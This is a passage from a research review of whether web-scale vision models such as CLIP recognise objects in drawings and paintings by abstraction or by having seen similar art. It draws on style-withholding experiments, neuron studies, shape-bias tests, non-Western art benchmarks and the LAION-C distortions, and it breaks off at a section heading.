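Training data seem to determine how much of the structure develops. In controlled experiments, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that models were more accurate on new combinations of concepts when their training covered more combinations, and that adding more data did not drive the improvement. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that image generators also gained more from seeing more distinct combinations than from seeing more examples of each. The experiments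 in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) used artificial scenes with up to two objects and varied the share of possible objects that a CLIP-style model saw in training. When the share was low, accuracy on unseen objects was near that of a model that ignores which properties go together, and it rose to almost perfect once the share was high enough.

These results suggest that networks like CLIP could in principle recognise objects by abstraction, but that they may need to see a large share of the possible combinations in training, though not all of them. Researchers can list every combination in artificial scenes, but not on the web.

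### How much invariance varied styles teach

The sketch experiments support a middle position, in which training on varied art helps a model cope with styles it hasn't seen, but only partly. This can be measured as the share of the performance gap between training on photographs alone and training with nothing withheld that the other styles closed. The share was a little over two fifths for sketches and clip art, about a quarter for infographics, 8% for doodles, and zero for paintings, where training on photographs alone already gave most of the performance. Adding sketches of unrelated objects raises the share for sketches to about 70%.

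These shares depend on which model is used as the reference. A model trained on photographs and all the sketches, without the other styles, scored 50.3% on the tested sketches, while the model trained on everything scored 44.3%. The total size of the training set was fixed, so adding paintings and clip art left room for fewer sketches, which probably explains the difference. With 50.3% as the reference, the other styles closed only about a third of the gap. The baseline's training data also included some art, because about a tenth of DomainNet's "photographs" are renditions.

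The number of pictures needed to close the rest of the gap favours coverage. Kempf and colleagues returned the withheld pictures of the tested classes to the training data in steps, from 5% to 80%. Except with doodles, accuracy rose in roughly a straight line, and models needed all of the pictures to reach the top score. If a model already had a good concept of an axe and only had to learn how axes look in pencil, the first few sketched axes should have brought most of the benefit.

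These results come from small models with low scores, and it is uncertain how well they carry over to web-scale models. Kempf and colleagues repeated the sketch and clip art tests with two web datasets as the base, CC3M and CC12M, and were confident that the pattern holds across sizes. But the gain on sketches from adding other styles shrank from about 11 points with ImageNet-Captions to under 4 with CC3M and about 3 with CC12M. CC12M already contains many sketches and pieces of clip art, and the model trained on CC12M plus only the photographs from DomainNet scored 48.3% on sketches. It is harder to claim that a style has been withheld when the training data resemble the web.

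CC12M also produced the largest loss from partial exposure. Adding DomainNet sketches of the 330 untested classes lowered accuracy on the tested sketches from 48.3% to 41.7%. The model had presumably learned something about sketched lions and tractors from the web, and the added sketches of other classes made it worse at using that knowledge.

The template captions could bias the results in either direction. Each one names the object in the same words that the test uses, which is much easier to learn from than a web caption that may not mention the object. But the templates also pair DomainNet's sketches with only a short, fixed list of names, which encourages the shortcut. Web captions for sketches use a far wider vocabulary, so the bias might be weaker in a model trained on them.

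DomainNet has only five styles of rendition, so a model trained without one can learn from at most four others, and not all of them help. The web also has etchings, embroidery, tattoos, graffiti and comic strips. Training on more styles might increase invariance, but four are too few to show whether the gains would continue or level off. Kempf and colleagues suggested sorting LAION's images by style and using LAION-Natural as the base, which would allow the same experiment with tens of millions of images, but they did not have the computing power to run it.

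## What the models respond to: neurons and shape

Accuracy scores don't show how a model recognises a drawing, so researchers have recorded which pictures activate a model's internal units and tested whether it classifies objects by shape or surface texture. The most direct evidence for abstraction comes from this work, but the CLIP models studied had almost certainly been trained on art.

### Units that respond to one subject in many depictions

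Each unit, or neuron, in an image network produces a number, called its activation, for each picture. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the units near the end of CLIP's image network. One of them responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and a picture of the written word "spider". The researchers compared it to a cell in the human brain that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. They contrasted it with a unit from an older network, Inception v1, that responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text.

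OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, which announced the discovery, suggested that abstraction may be a mechanism shared by artificial and natural vision. It linked the neurons to CLIP's high scores on tests such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

Goh and colleagues mainly used three methods to work out what a unit responds to. They searched a large set of images for those that activated it most, which is how they first noticed the Spider-Man unit. They also adjusted an artificial image step by step to maximise the unit's activation. Finally, they turned English words into pictures and recorded which ones the unit responded to. In a sample of 50 units from one layer, 76% had a single understandable theme, 18% combined several, and 6% made no sense to the researchers.

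The images that activate a unit most don't show what else activates it, so for a unit that responds to Donald Trump, the researchers collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them into categories by hand. Over 90% of the images that raised its activation by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The unit responded strongly to caricatures and effigies of him in many media, and more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence.

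This is good evidence that some CLIP units respond to a subject across several kinds of depiction. But according to the appendix to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the test images came from the same distribution as the training data. The training data probably contained many images similar to the comic-book Spider-Man in the test set, so we would expect the unit to respond to him whether it relied on abstraction or on having seen similar art. Goh and colleagues also found that people with their own unit tend to appear often in the dataset.

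A unit's response also doesn't show how much it contributes to the model's answers. Goh and colleagues tested this for some units that respond to emotions, and found that artificially raising their activation while CLIP processed a blank image increased the score for the matching emotion word. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) traced each unit's effect on CLIP's output through later layers and found it significant for fewer than 2% of images. One striking unit therefore explains little about how CLIP handles drawings in general.

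### Why a written name is weaker evidence

The word "spider" looks nothing like a spider, so a model can connect the two only by learning an association. CLIP's training encourages this because a photograph of a spider and a poster with the word on it are both likely to have captions that mention spiders. A neuron that responds to both has learned that the two kinds of picture go with similar captions, but it hasn't recognised a shared form.

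The same could be true of its response to drawings. CLIP might have one detector for photographs of Spider-Man, another for comic-book versions and a third for the word, feeding into a single unit. Or it might have learned a pattern, such as the costume's web and eye shapes, that it can pick out in any style. The unit could give the same responses in either case, but only in the second would it represent a depiction-invariant concept.

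CLIP seems to group dissimilar things in one unit. Goh and colleagues describe a unit that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except spelling. They generally think of CLIP's units as visual versions of topics, which can include loosely associated things. For example, a "morning" unit responds to pictures of breakfast.

CLIP's understanding of written words also has limits that roughly match its training data. The captions were filtered for English, but some units respond to "merci" and "danke" as well as to "thank you". The researchers found no example of CLIP connecting a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning, although it could identify the script. They suggested that more text in Latin-alphabet languages may have ended up in the training data, or that a model that has already learned the alphabet may need fewer examples to learn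 another language that uses it.

Written words can override the object in a picture. When Goh and colleagues wrote "pizza" eight times across a photograph of a chihuahua, a classifier built on CLIP's features gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%. Writing "trash" across 1,000 ImageNet photographs made the classifier label 95.4% of them as waste containers. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested words printed in ink of a conflicting colour and found that models favoured the word over the ink colour. In more realistic pictures, such as a green stop sign, CLIP's answer depended on whether the text or the colour was more prominent. These results suggest that text is a separate cue that competes with an object's appearance.

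Other CLIP units respond to how a picture was drawn, rendered or photographed. This fits the theoretical idea that a network needs separate parts for object and style in order to combine them in new ways. But a unit for etchings, say, presumably develops only if the training data include etchings, so style units can't show how CLIP would handle a style missing from that data.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

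A pencil sketch keeps an animal's outline but usually not the texture of its fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured whether shape or texture decides a network's answer.

For example, they started with a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71.1% for the first and "Indian elephant" 81.4% for the second. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make a cat covered in elephant skin. For this image, the ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

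The full test has 1,280 such images, made from 16 categories, and the researchers left out the few in which the shape and the texture belonged to the same category. A model's shape bias is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of images it classified by shape and N_texture the number it classified by texture. The cat with elephant skin adds one to N_texture for the ResNet-50. If a model answers "knife", the image counts towards neither number. Ten people also took the test, seeing each picture for a fraction of a second before choosing one of the 16 categories.

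Geirhos and colleagues had first tested networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, which the networks recognised much less accurately than people did. They realised this might only show that the networks had not been trained on such pictures. The conflict images look more like photographs, so they were meant to measure the use of shape without also testing an unfamiliar style.

### The scores of web-scale models

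In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues ran the same test on CLIP and on multimodal chat models, which connect an image network to a large language model. They asked the chat models which of the 16 categories best described each image. The table's scores for people and the four ImageNet classifiers come from the original study, and the rest come from Gavrikov and colleagues.

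| Who or what took the test | Kind | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Ten volunteers | 95.9 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet classifier | 17.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classifier | 22.1 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet classifier | 31.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet classifier | 42.9 |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | Web-scale model | about 21 |
| CLIP with a ViT-L/14 | Web-scale model | about 60 |
| EVA01-CLIP-g/14 | Web-scale model | 66.0 |
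| GPT-4V | Chat model | 47.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | Chat model | 64.1 |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | Chat model | 73.8 |

The ViT-L/14 is a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. CLIP models of this type use shape far more than the ImageNet classifiers do, but less than people do. Larger models don't necessarily use shape more. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared two CLIP models trained on the same 80 million images, and the larger scored 54% for shape use and the smaller 63%.

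CLIP's ResNet-50 scored no higher on shape bias than the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so training on hundreds of millions of web images, including art, apparently didn't make this type of network rely more on shape. Yet Radford and colleagues' robust zero-shot models included ResNets as well as transformers, so a high shape-bias score doesn't seem necessary for CLIP's advantage on shifted test sets. Goh and colleagues studied multimodal units mainly in a ResNet, so the two findings that appear to support abstraction, these units and the high shape scores, come from different kinds of CLIP model.

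Chat models' scores depend partly on how the question is worded. By changing only the prompt, Gavrikov and colleagues raised one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% with little effect on its accuracy. Instructions affect people too. Their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to go by texture. GPT-4V's low score was unexpected. The model also refused to answer about a tenth of the questions, which lowered its accuracy but didn't affect its shape bias. GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 date from 2023, and their successors may score differently.

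### Problems with the shape-bias score

Because shape bias is a ratio, it doesn't show how well a model uses shape or texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a model that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. A model's shape bias can also rise because it gets worse at recognising textures.

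Many of the conflict images are also hard to recognise. When ImageNet-trained networks chose among all their classes instead of the 16 categories, they identified the shape in 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%. People often disagreed about which texture an image showed. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the conflicting texture from the background, while leaving it on the object, changed the scores considerably. This shouldn't happen if the scores measure only how well a model represents shape.

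Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that presents shape and texture separately. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories, half of which are easiest to recognise by shape and half by texture. For each kind of cue, they computed

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ,

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking of all its classes. A correct first choice counts as 1, a second choice as 1/2 and a hundredth as 1/100. They then defined shape preference as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

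On this test, the ImageNet ResNet-50 showed almost no preference. Its texture score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original test, which casts some doubt on the original finding, at least for this network. Three models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, all showed a statistically significant preference for shape, while only one did on the original test. The better test therefore supports the claim that CLIP relies on shape more than ImageNet models do, although the difference may be smaller than the original scores suggest.

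DINOv2, a family of image models trained without captions, also preferred shape. Its 142 million training images came largely from the web too, so the result doesn't show whether models need art to develop this preference.

*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) used a procedure closer to tests of young children, measuring how similar a network's internal representations of different pictures are. When the pictures had clean backgrounds, most models showed a shape bias, including networks trained only on ImageNet. These networks seem to represent shape even when their final classifier relies more on texture.

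### Learning shape with and without drawings

A model that relies on shape should cope better with line drawings, but a web-trained model could have learned to rely on shape from drawings in its training data. *Learning Dense Correspondences between Photos and Sketches* (2023) trained a small ResNet to match photographs with sketches. The network's shape bias was 46%, compared with 20% for the same network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and 29% for one trained on them with a contrastive method.

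Geirhos and colleagues obtained an even larger effect using the styles of paintings but no painters' depictions of the objects. They converted every ImageNet training photograph to the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on the result had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. It also labelled ordinary photographs fairly well, with the correct answer among its top five guesses 82.6% of the time. This supports the idea that varied depictions teach abstraction, although the variety came from art.

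Other methods of making networks rely on shape don't appear to need art. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks became shape-based when trained on ImageNet and similar collections using a schedule based on how human vision develops. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that guiding an image network with language during training shifted it markedly from texture towards shape.

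Language could therefore explain some of CLIP's shape bias. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) speculated that the bias comes from the objective of matching images with text. Gavrikov and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered one CLIP model's shape-bias score from 59.8% to 32.1%, but *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* reports that contrastive fine-tuning on the same photographs preserved the bias. The training method therefore affects the score, even though Fang and colleagues found that it did not explain CLIP's robustness. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored low despite having the same image-text objective, which suggests that the network design matters too.

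### Measuring models trained without art

Repeating these measurements on models trained without art would help to separate the explanations. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have trained pairs of models that use the same network and the same number of images. One model in each pair was trained on LAION-Natural and the other on a mixture that includes millions of renditions. Researchers could use Kim and colleagues' test to compare the two models' sensitivity to shape. They could also find units in the photograph-only model that respond to dogs and check whether those units respond to sketches of dogs.

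If abstraction from photographs is enough, the two models should be about equally sensitive to shape, and the dog units should respond to sketches. If the units respond only to photographs, CLIP's multimodal units probably depend on art in the training data. The large loss of accuracy on renditions makes it more likely that the units respond only to photographs, but a model could have units that respond to sketches without using them in its final answer.

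None of the studies of units and shape described here ran this comparison, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured only accuracy. Kempf and colleagues came closest by comparing shared features and circuits across styles in small models. They found that doodles could mix with other pictures in a model's output without becoming easier to recognise, so the experiment should do more than record responses. Researchers would also need to switch off the units that respond to both photographs and sketches, and check whether accuracy on sketches falls.

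## Tests on styles and distortions that are rare on the web

Researchers can also test the two explanations on models they can't retrain, using images that are rare on the web but whose objects people recognise easily. Accuracy should fall on these images if the models rely on having seen similar ones in training, and hold up if they recognise objects by abstraction. Some researchers use non-Western art, which is probably scarcer in web datasets, and others invent distortions that web pages are unlikely to contain.

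### What a test on a rare style needs

Suppose a model is tested on a picture of a horse in a Mughal miniature, a small, finely detailed painting from the courts of early modern India. The web has a huge number of horse pictures but probably few Mughal miniatures, so a model that answers "horse" has handled a rare style. If the miniature showed a court instrument that people seldom photograph, a wrong answer would be weaker evidence about how the model handles the style, because CLIP does worse on rare concepts in any style.

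A convincing test would have models identify common objects in an uncommon style and, for comparison, the same objects in a familiar style. It would also need people's scores, to confirm that the objects are recognisable, and a count of how often the uncommon style appears in the training data. That count is hard to get for commercial models, whose makers rarely publish their data. It also differs from model to model: Chinese ink paintings may be scarce among images with English captions, but a model trained on Chinese web pages has probably seen plenty.

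The 2026 benchmarks of non-Western art discussed below meet few of these conditions. They mostly test whether a model can date a work, judge its quality or explain its meaning, not whether it can recognise objects. A model can recognise the horse in the miniature without being able to date the painting, and it could date the painting from its border and colours without recognising the horse.

Recognising an object in any style means disregarding the style, while dating a picture depends on it. A network can do both if it represents object and style separately, as in the theory of Uselis and colleagues. But a model that could recognise a horse in any style, and had learned nothing about Indian history, would still fail to date the painting.

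### Chinese works from the Palace Museum

*CARTBENCH* (2026) tests both skills on the same works, using images of 1,589 objects from the Palace Museum in Beijing, which include paintings, calligraphy, sculpture, ceramics and stationery. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI chat model, wrote 14,421 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from the museum's catalogue descriptions. An art expert checked 1,000 of the questions and found one error.

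The questions come in six types. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of these types for six of the nine chat models.

| Model | Main subject | Scene or activity | Visible symbols | Period, from style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 88 | 94 | 81 | 56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84 | 90 | 78 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82 | 89 | 72 | 44 |
| GPT-5-nano | 62 | 73 | 61 | 27 |
| GLM-4.5V | 59 | 67 | 56 | 29 |
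| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51 | 54 | 47 | 31 |

Every model was much better at naming the subject than at inferring the period, by 32 points for the largest Qwen model. A benchmark with only period questions would have made these models look almost unable to recognise Chinese art, although the better ones identified the subject more than 80% of the time.

These scores seem to be only weak evidence against the strict version of coverage. Many of the images are museum photographs of bowls, inkstones and statues, and recognising a bowl in a photograph doesn't require abstracting from style. The published scores for subject questions aren't broken down by category, so the paintings can't be assessed separately. The benchmark also has no matching set of Western paintings, so it's unclear whether 88% is lower than the same model would score on more familiar art.

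The format also makes the questions easier, because a model that picks from a few options, or between true and false, can get many answers right by eliminating the unlikely ones. *CARTBENCH* acknowledges that the machine-written wrong answers may follow patterns that a model could exploit. Gemini's low scores on these questions may be partly due to the form of its answers. On a separate task that asked for a text with four fixed headings, it included all four only 26% of the time.

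It is also unclear whether the pictures were new to the models. The team found them through Wikidata, a public database that links to more than 127,000 Palace Museum objects with images. Training sets collected from the web could easily include some of the same files, so those test pictures would be near copies of training images.

The Qwen models handle both Chinese and English well, and their training data presumably contain more Chinese material than OpenAI's. The largest Qwen model beat GPT-5-mini by about 4 points on subjects and 10 points on periods. If the training data caused this difference, the extra Chinese material helped more with art history than with recognising what a work shows. The models also differ in size and in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence about the effect of training coverage.

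### Indian and Western artefacts

The best-known results in this area show a gap between Western and non-Western works. In *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Ranjan, Jha and colleagues (2026) built a test of 600 questions about 1,600 Indian artefacts, from prehistoric pottery to modern works. The tasks include putting four artefacts in order of age, choosing an artefact's period, and picking out a material that did not exist when it was made. None of the six tasks is to identify the object. The best of ten models, GPT-5.2, answered 58.7% correctly.

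In a pilot, Ranjan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about 84 Western artefacts from the Cleveland Museum of Art. It chose the right period for 67.9% of them, compared with 60.3% of the Indian artefacts. They say this gap is consistent with non-Western heritage being harder for current models, probably because of what the training data contain. They stress that the pilot is small.

A gap of 7.6 points could easily arise by chance. With 100 Indian questions and 84 Western ones, the standard error of the difference (how much it would typically vary between random samples of artefacts) is about 7 points. The gap on the question about materials is less likely to be due to chance. GPT-4o scored 97.6% for Western artefacts and 85.3% for Indian ones, a difference of about three standard errors. But that question is about the history of technology, and a model could get it wrong even after recognising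 the object perfectly.

The two sets differ in other ways that could produce a gap:

- The Western artefacts fall into four broad groups: Greek and Roman, medieval, Renaissance and modern European. The Indian ones fall into eight periods, including separate early and late medieval ones, and 68% of the wrong answers about Indian periods were only one period out.
- "Renaissance" is a common word in captions. A model may see correctly that two Indian sculptures share a style and still not know which label historians give it. That would be a gap in vocabulary and not in vision.
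- Dates for Indian artefacts depend on contested boundaries. One list in the study starts the Classical period in AD 200, and another starts it in 200 BCE.
- The mix of periods affects the average. GPT-4o got none of the Iron Age or early medieval artefacts right, but about three quarters of the prehistoric ones.
- The images come from different museums, whose photographs may differ in quality.

Ranjan and colleagues' analysis of errors gives a better reason not to blame object recognition. They read 96 of GPT-4o's wrong answers, 16 from each task. Only 8% came from misreading the image, and 29% came from missing knowledge. In the other 63%, the model failed to relate several artefacts to each other in time, for example by describing each one's period correctly but putting them in the wrong order. For the task of choosing a period, three of the 16 errors were visual and twelve were gaps in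 knowledge.

When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was told the object's type and main material in words, its accuracy rose from 40.1% to 40.8% on a sample of 120 questions. If the model had been failing because it couldn't recognise the objects, this information should have helped much more.

### Marks for quality and interpretation

Benchmarks that test judgements of quality are even further from object recognition. *HanMoVLM* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had models rate Chinese paintings from 0 to 5. For genuine paintings, the correct rating was based on auction valuations, with 5 for the most valuable tenth, 4 for the next half and 3 for the rest. For computer-generated paintings, Gemini 3 Pro set the correct rating, from 0 to 3, and people then reviewed it.

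On 600 test paintings, GPT-5.1 gave the correct rating 18% of the time, about as often as random choice among six ratings would. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34%, but it had an advantage because it had supplied some of the ratings. A valuation also reflects the painter's fame and the painting's past owners, which a model cannot see. Yang and colleagues assume that models can identify mountains or rivers in Chinese paintings, and set out to measure which abilities beyond that the models lack.

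One of the study's measures is closer to recognition and tests whether a model correctly classifies a painting as landscape, flowers and birds, or figures. Two small Qwen models did so for 72% and 73% of the paintings. After training on the study's 13,000 paintings and their expert-style analyses, they reached about 85%. Some of the improvement may come from better recognition of painted birds and people, and some from learning how the categories are assigned, since a mountain scene with travellers on a path could reasonably be classed as either landscape or figures.

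In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), fifteen models wrote critiques of 294 works from Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian art. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared each critique with an expert's and scored it from 1 to 5 for coverage, cultural fit, depth, accuracy and quality. Thirteen of the fifteen models scored higher on Western art, and the average gap was a fairly large 0.74 standard deviations.

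But the marks combine many abilities. A critique of a Japanese print would lose marks for depth if it mistook the figures for something else, or if it named every figure but missed the story. Yu and colleagues found that the models did worse at symbolism, history and philosophy than at describing what was visible. The marks are also uncertain, because human experts agreed only moderately with each other, and when the researchers tried using two judge models, the two disagreed so badly that the researchers went back to one.

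The consistent gap suggests that models know less about non-Western art, as one would expect if their training data contain less of it. It shows that coverage matters for knowledge about art, but we can't tell from these marks whether a model recognises a painted horse less often in an Indian miniature than in an English oil painting.

### Six distortions meant to be absent from the web

Tests that start from ordinary photographs avoid the problems of vocabulary and disputed dates, because the labels are reliable and the experimenter changes only how the picture looks. The standard test, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise, weather effects and digital artefacts such as heavy compression to ImageNet photographs. These distortions were new to models trained on ImageNet, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that they are no longer new to web-scale models, because the web is full of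 blurred and badly compressed pictures.

They therefore designed six distortions that they thought too artificial to occur often on the web.

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Patches of other photographs, matched for average colour, replace small tiles |
| Vertical lines | Short strokes in the local average colour, bent to follow nearby edges, replace the picture |
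| Glitched | Between 4 and 20 blocks slide sideways, and the colour channels drift apart |
| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid become lighter or darker |
| Geometric shapes | Between 150 and 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other shapes cover the picture |
| Stickers | Between 100 and 1,200 small patches of other photographs cover the picture |

Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, which gave 131,040 test images. They grouped the objects into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat, fruit and tool, so that people could take the test too. At the greatest strength, stickers and shapes hide more than 90% of the object. They chose this strength so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would score no better than chance, which is 6% with 16 classes.

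### How unlike web images they are

Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-scale models than ImageNet-C. One is that they searched the LAION data for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures. But they report no equivalent search for LAION-C's six distortions, which include mosaics and glitches. People make pictures out of many small photographs, and glitch effects are popular enough that a free tool for producing them inspired LAION-C's code. The web therefore probably contains images similar to at least these two distortions, though perhaps milder.

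Models also did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that LAION-C is further from the training data. But a picture can be difficult for other reasons. A dog that is 90% covered in a photograph would be hard to recognise even for a model trained on thousands of covered dogs.

The third is the Fréchet inception distance between two sets of images, which compares the averages and the spread of the lists of numbers that a network produces for them:

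FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average lists of the two sets and Σ₁ and Σ₂ their covariance matrices, which record how the numbers vary together. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

This shows that LAION-C as a whole is less similar to LAION as a whole, at least as measured by the CLIP model that produced the lists. It doesn't show that LAION lacks such pictures. A collection of only pencil sketches would probably also be far from LAION's average, yet LAION contains millions of drawings. Counting the most similar training images, as the similarity-gap study did for sketches, would be a better check. Until someone does that, it is safer to describe the six distortions as rare in web data, some more so than others.

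### Models against people

Nineteen students took the test in a darkened room. Each picture stayed on screen for 2.5 seconds, and the students then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. They practised on different distortions so that they would not get used to the ones in the test. Each student saw 300 pictures for each of two of the six distortions, so about six students saw each distortion.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. The CLIP model is OpenAI's ViT-L/14, further trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. EVA-G is the image network with the highest overall score. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

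| Distortion | ResNet-50 | CLIP | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 49.8 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 55.4 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 22.4 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
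| All six | 19.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers, though people were far ahead a few years earlier. This holds overall, but the models' lead comes from the last three distortions. On mosaics, the best person beat every model in the published results by at least four points. On glitched pictures, a smaller EVA model came within half a point of the best person, and on vertical lines it was three points ahead. With 300 answers per person, differences of this size could be noise. The "best person" is also a composite of several people, since nobody saw all six distortions.

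Two chat models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54% and 50%, about the same as people. Newer models may do better.

When the models were right, they were often right about different pictures from people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of pictures on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a model gets 80% right and a person 50% (invented numbers). Unrelated errors would make them agree on half of the pictures. If they actually agree on 60%, κ is 0.2. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures. Across the models, κ never went much above 0.4.

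One likely reason is that models use the background. When stickers hide nearly all of a fish, a few visible patches of blue water may be enough to suggest a fish, and Li and colleagues think the models exploit such clues. A correct answer based on these clues does not show whether the model has a concept of a fish that works in any style.

### Whether the result counts for abstraction

The web-scale models cope with the distortions much better than the ResNet-50 does, even though the distortions were rare or absent in the web-scale models' training data. Having seen the exact distortions therefore can't fully explain their performance. This is some evidence for abstraction.

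But the scores don't closely follow the amount of web data. A medium-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled dataset related to ImageNet, scored 47.1%. Two CLIP models trained on about two billion web images, and then on ImageNet, scored only 36.4% and 42.3%. The three models also differ in design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, but something besides the variety of web images seems to matter for these distortions.

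The training method may be part of the explanation. EVA-G first went through masked image modelling, which trains a network to predict the hidden parts of a picture. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may help with stickers and shapes. If so, masking helped EVA-G recognise covered objects even though its web data contained nothing like these pictures. A training procedure can therefore prepare a model for a distortion that is missing from its dataset.

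Li and colleagues also found that a model did much better on the distortions after training on them. They further trained a very large CLIP model, pretrained on LAION's two billion images, on 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six distortions applied. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, and on vertical lines alone from 51% to 94%, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs stayed above 99%. They ran this experiment to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify, and they suspect that the retrained model relies on features that people don't use.

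The experiment tests the effect of coverage by comparing the model before and after it saw the distortion. Before exposure, the model did far better than chance but fell far short of the accuracy the pictures allowed, much as Kempf and colleagues' small models did with unseen sketches. What it had learned elsewhere carried over in part, and seeing the distortion itself closed much of the remaining gap.

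All the web-scale models in the test had also trained on art, which may have taught them to recognise objects without their usual texture. Testing Mayilvahanan and colleagues' models, trained with and without renditions, on LAION-C would show how much art helps with distortions that are not art. If both kinds of model did equally well, the ability would have to come from photographs or from the training method.

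### Distorted photographs and drawn objects

Four of the six distortions keep parts of the original photograph. Real fur is still visible between the stickers, and a checkerboard changes the brightness of the fur without removing it. A model that relies on texture could therefore do well on these four and still fail on sketches.

Mosaics and vertical lines are the LAION-C distortions most relevant to painting, because they replace a photograph's fine detail and leave only the rough arrangement of colours, as broad brushstrokes might. On these two, the best models only match people, at roughly 50% to 60% accuracy. These results suggest that a web-scale model can often recognise an object without photographic texture, in a kind of image it has probably rarely seen. But both distortions keep colour, which ImageNet-Sketch images lack.

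LAION-C's distortions also keep the object's shape. Every image starts as a photograph, so beneath the lines or tiles a dog still has its real proportions and position. Artists change the object itself. A cartoonist may give the dog a huge head and two legs, and some rock artists drew an animal in profile with its horns turned towards the viewer. A viewer has to see past these conventions as well as the missing detail, and tiling or scrambling a photograph does not reproduce them.

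## What either answer means for claims of general robustness

Developers often report accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as evidence that a model is robust in general. They reason that renditions are unfamiliar to the model, so if it recognises them, it should cope with other unfamiliar images too.

If coverage explains the scores, they don't support a claim of general robustness, because the renditions were already familiar from training. They still support the narrower claim that the model works on styles that are common on the web. A company could reasonably use such a model to sort clip art, but the scores would give it no reason to expect good results on the hand-drawn plans in its own archive. Under the looser version of coverage, the claim extends to pairings of object and style that are rare online, as long as each is common on its own.

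If a model recognises objects in art by abstraction, that would support a claim that it is robust to unseen styles, including styles nobody has invented yet. It would not establish robustness to other kinds of change. A model that could recognise a dog in any artist's style might still fail on a badly blurred photograph or an animal it has rarely seen.

### Scores of recent encoders

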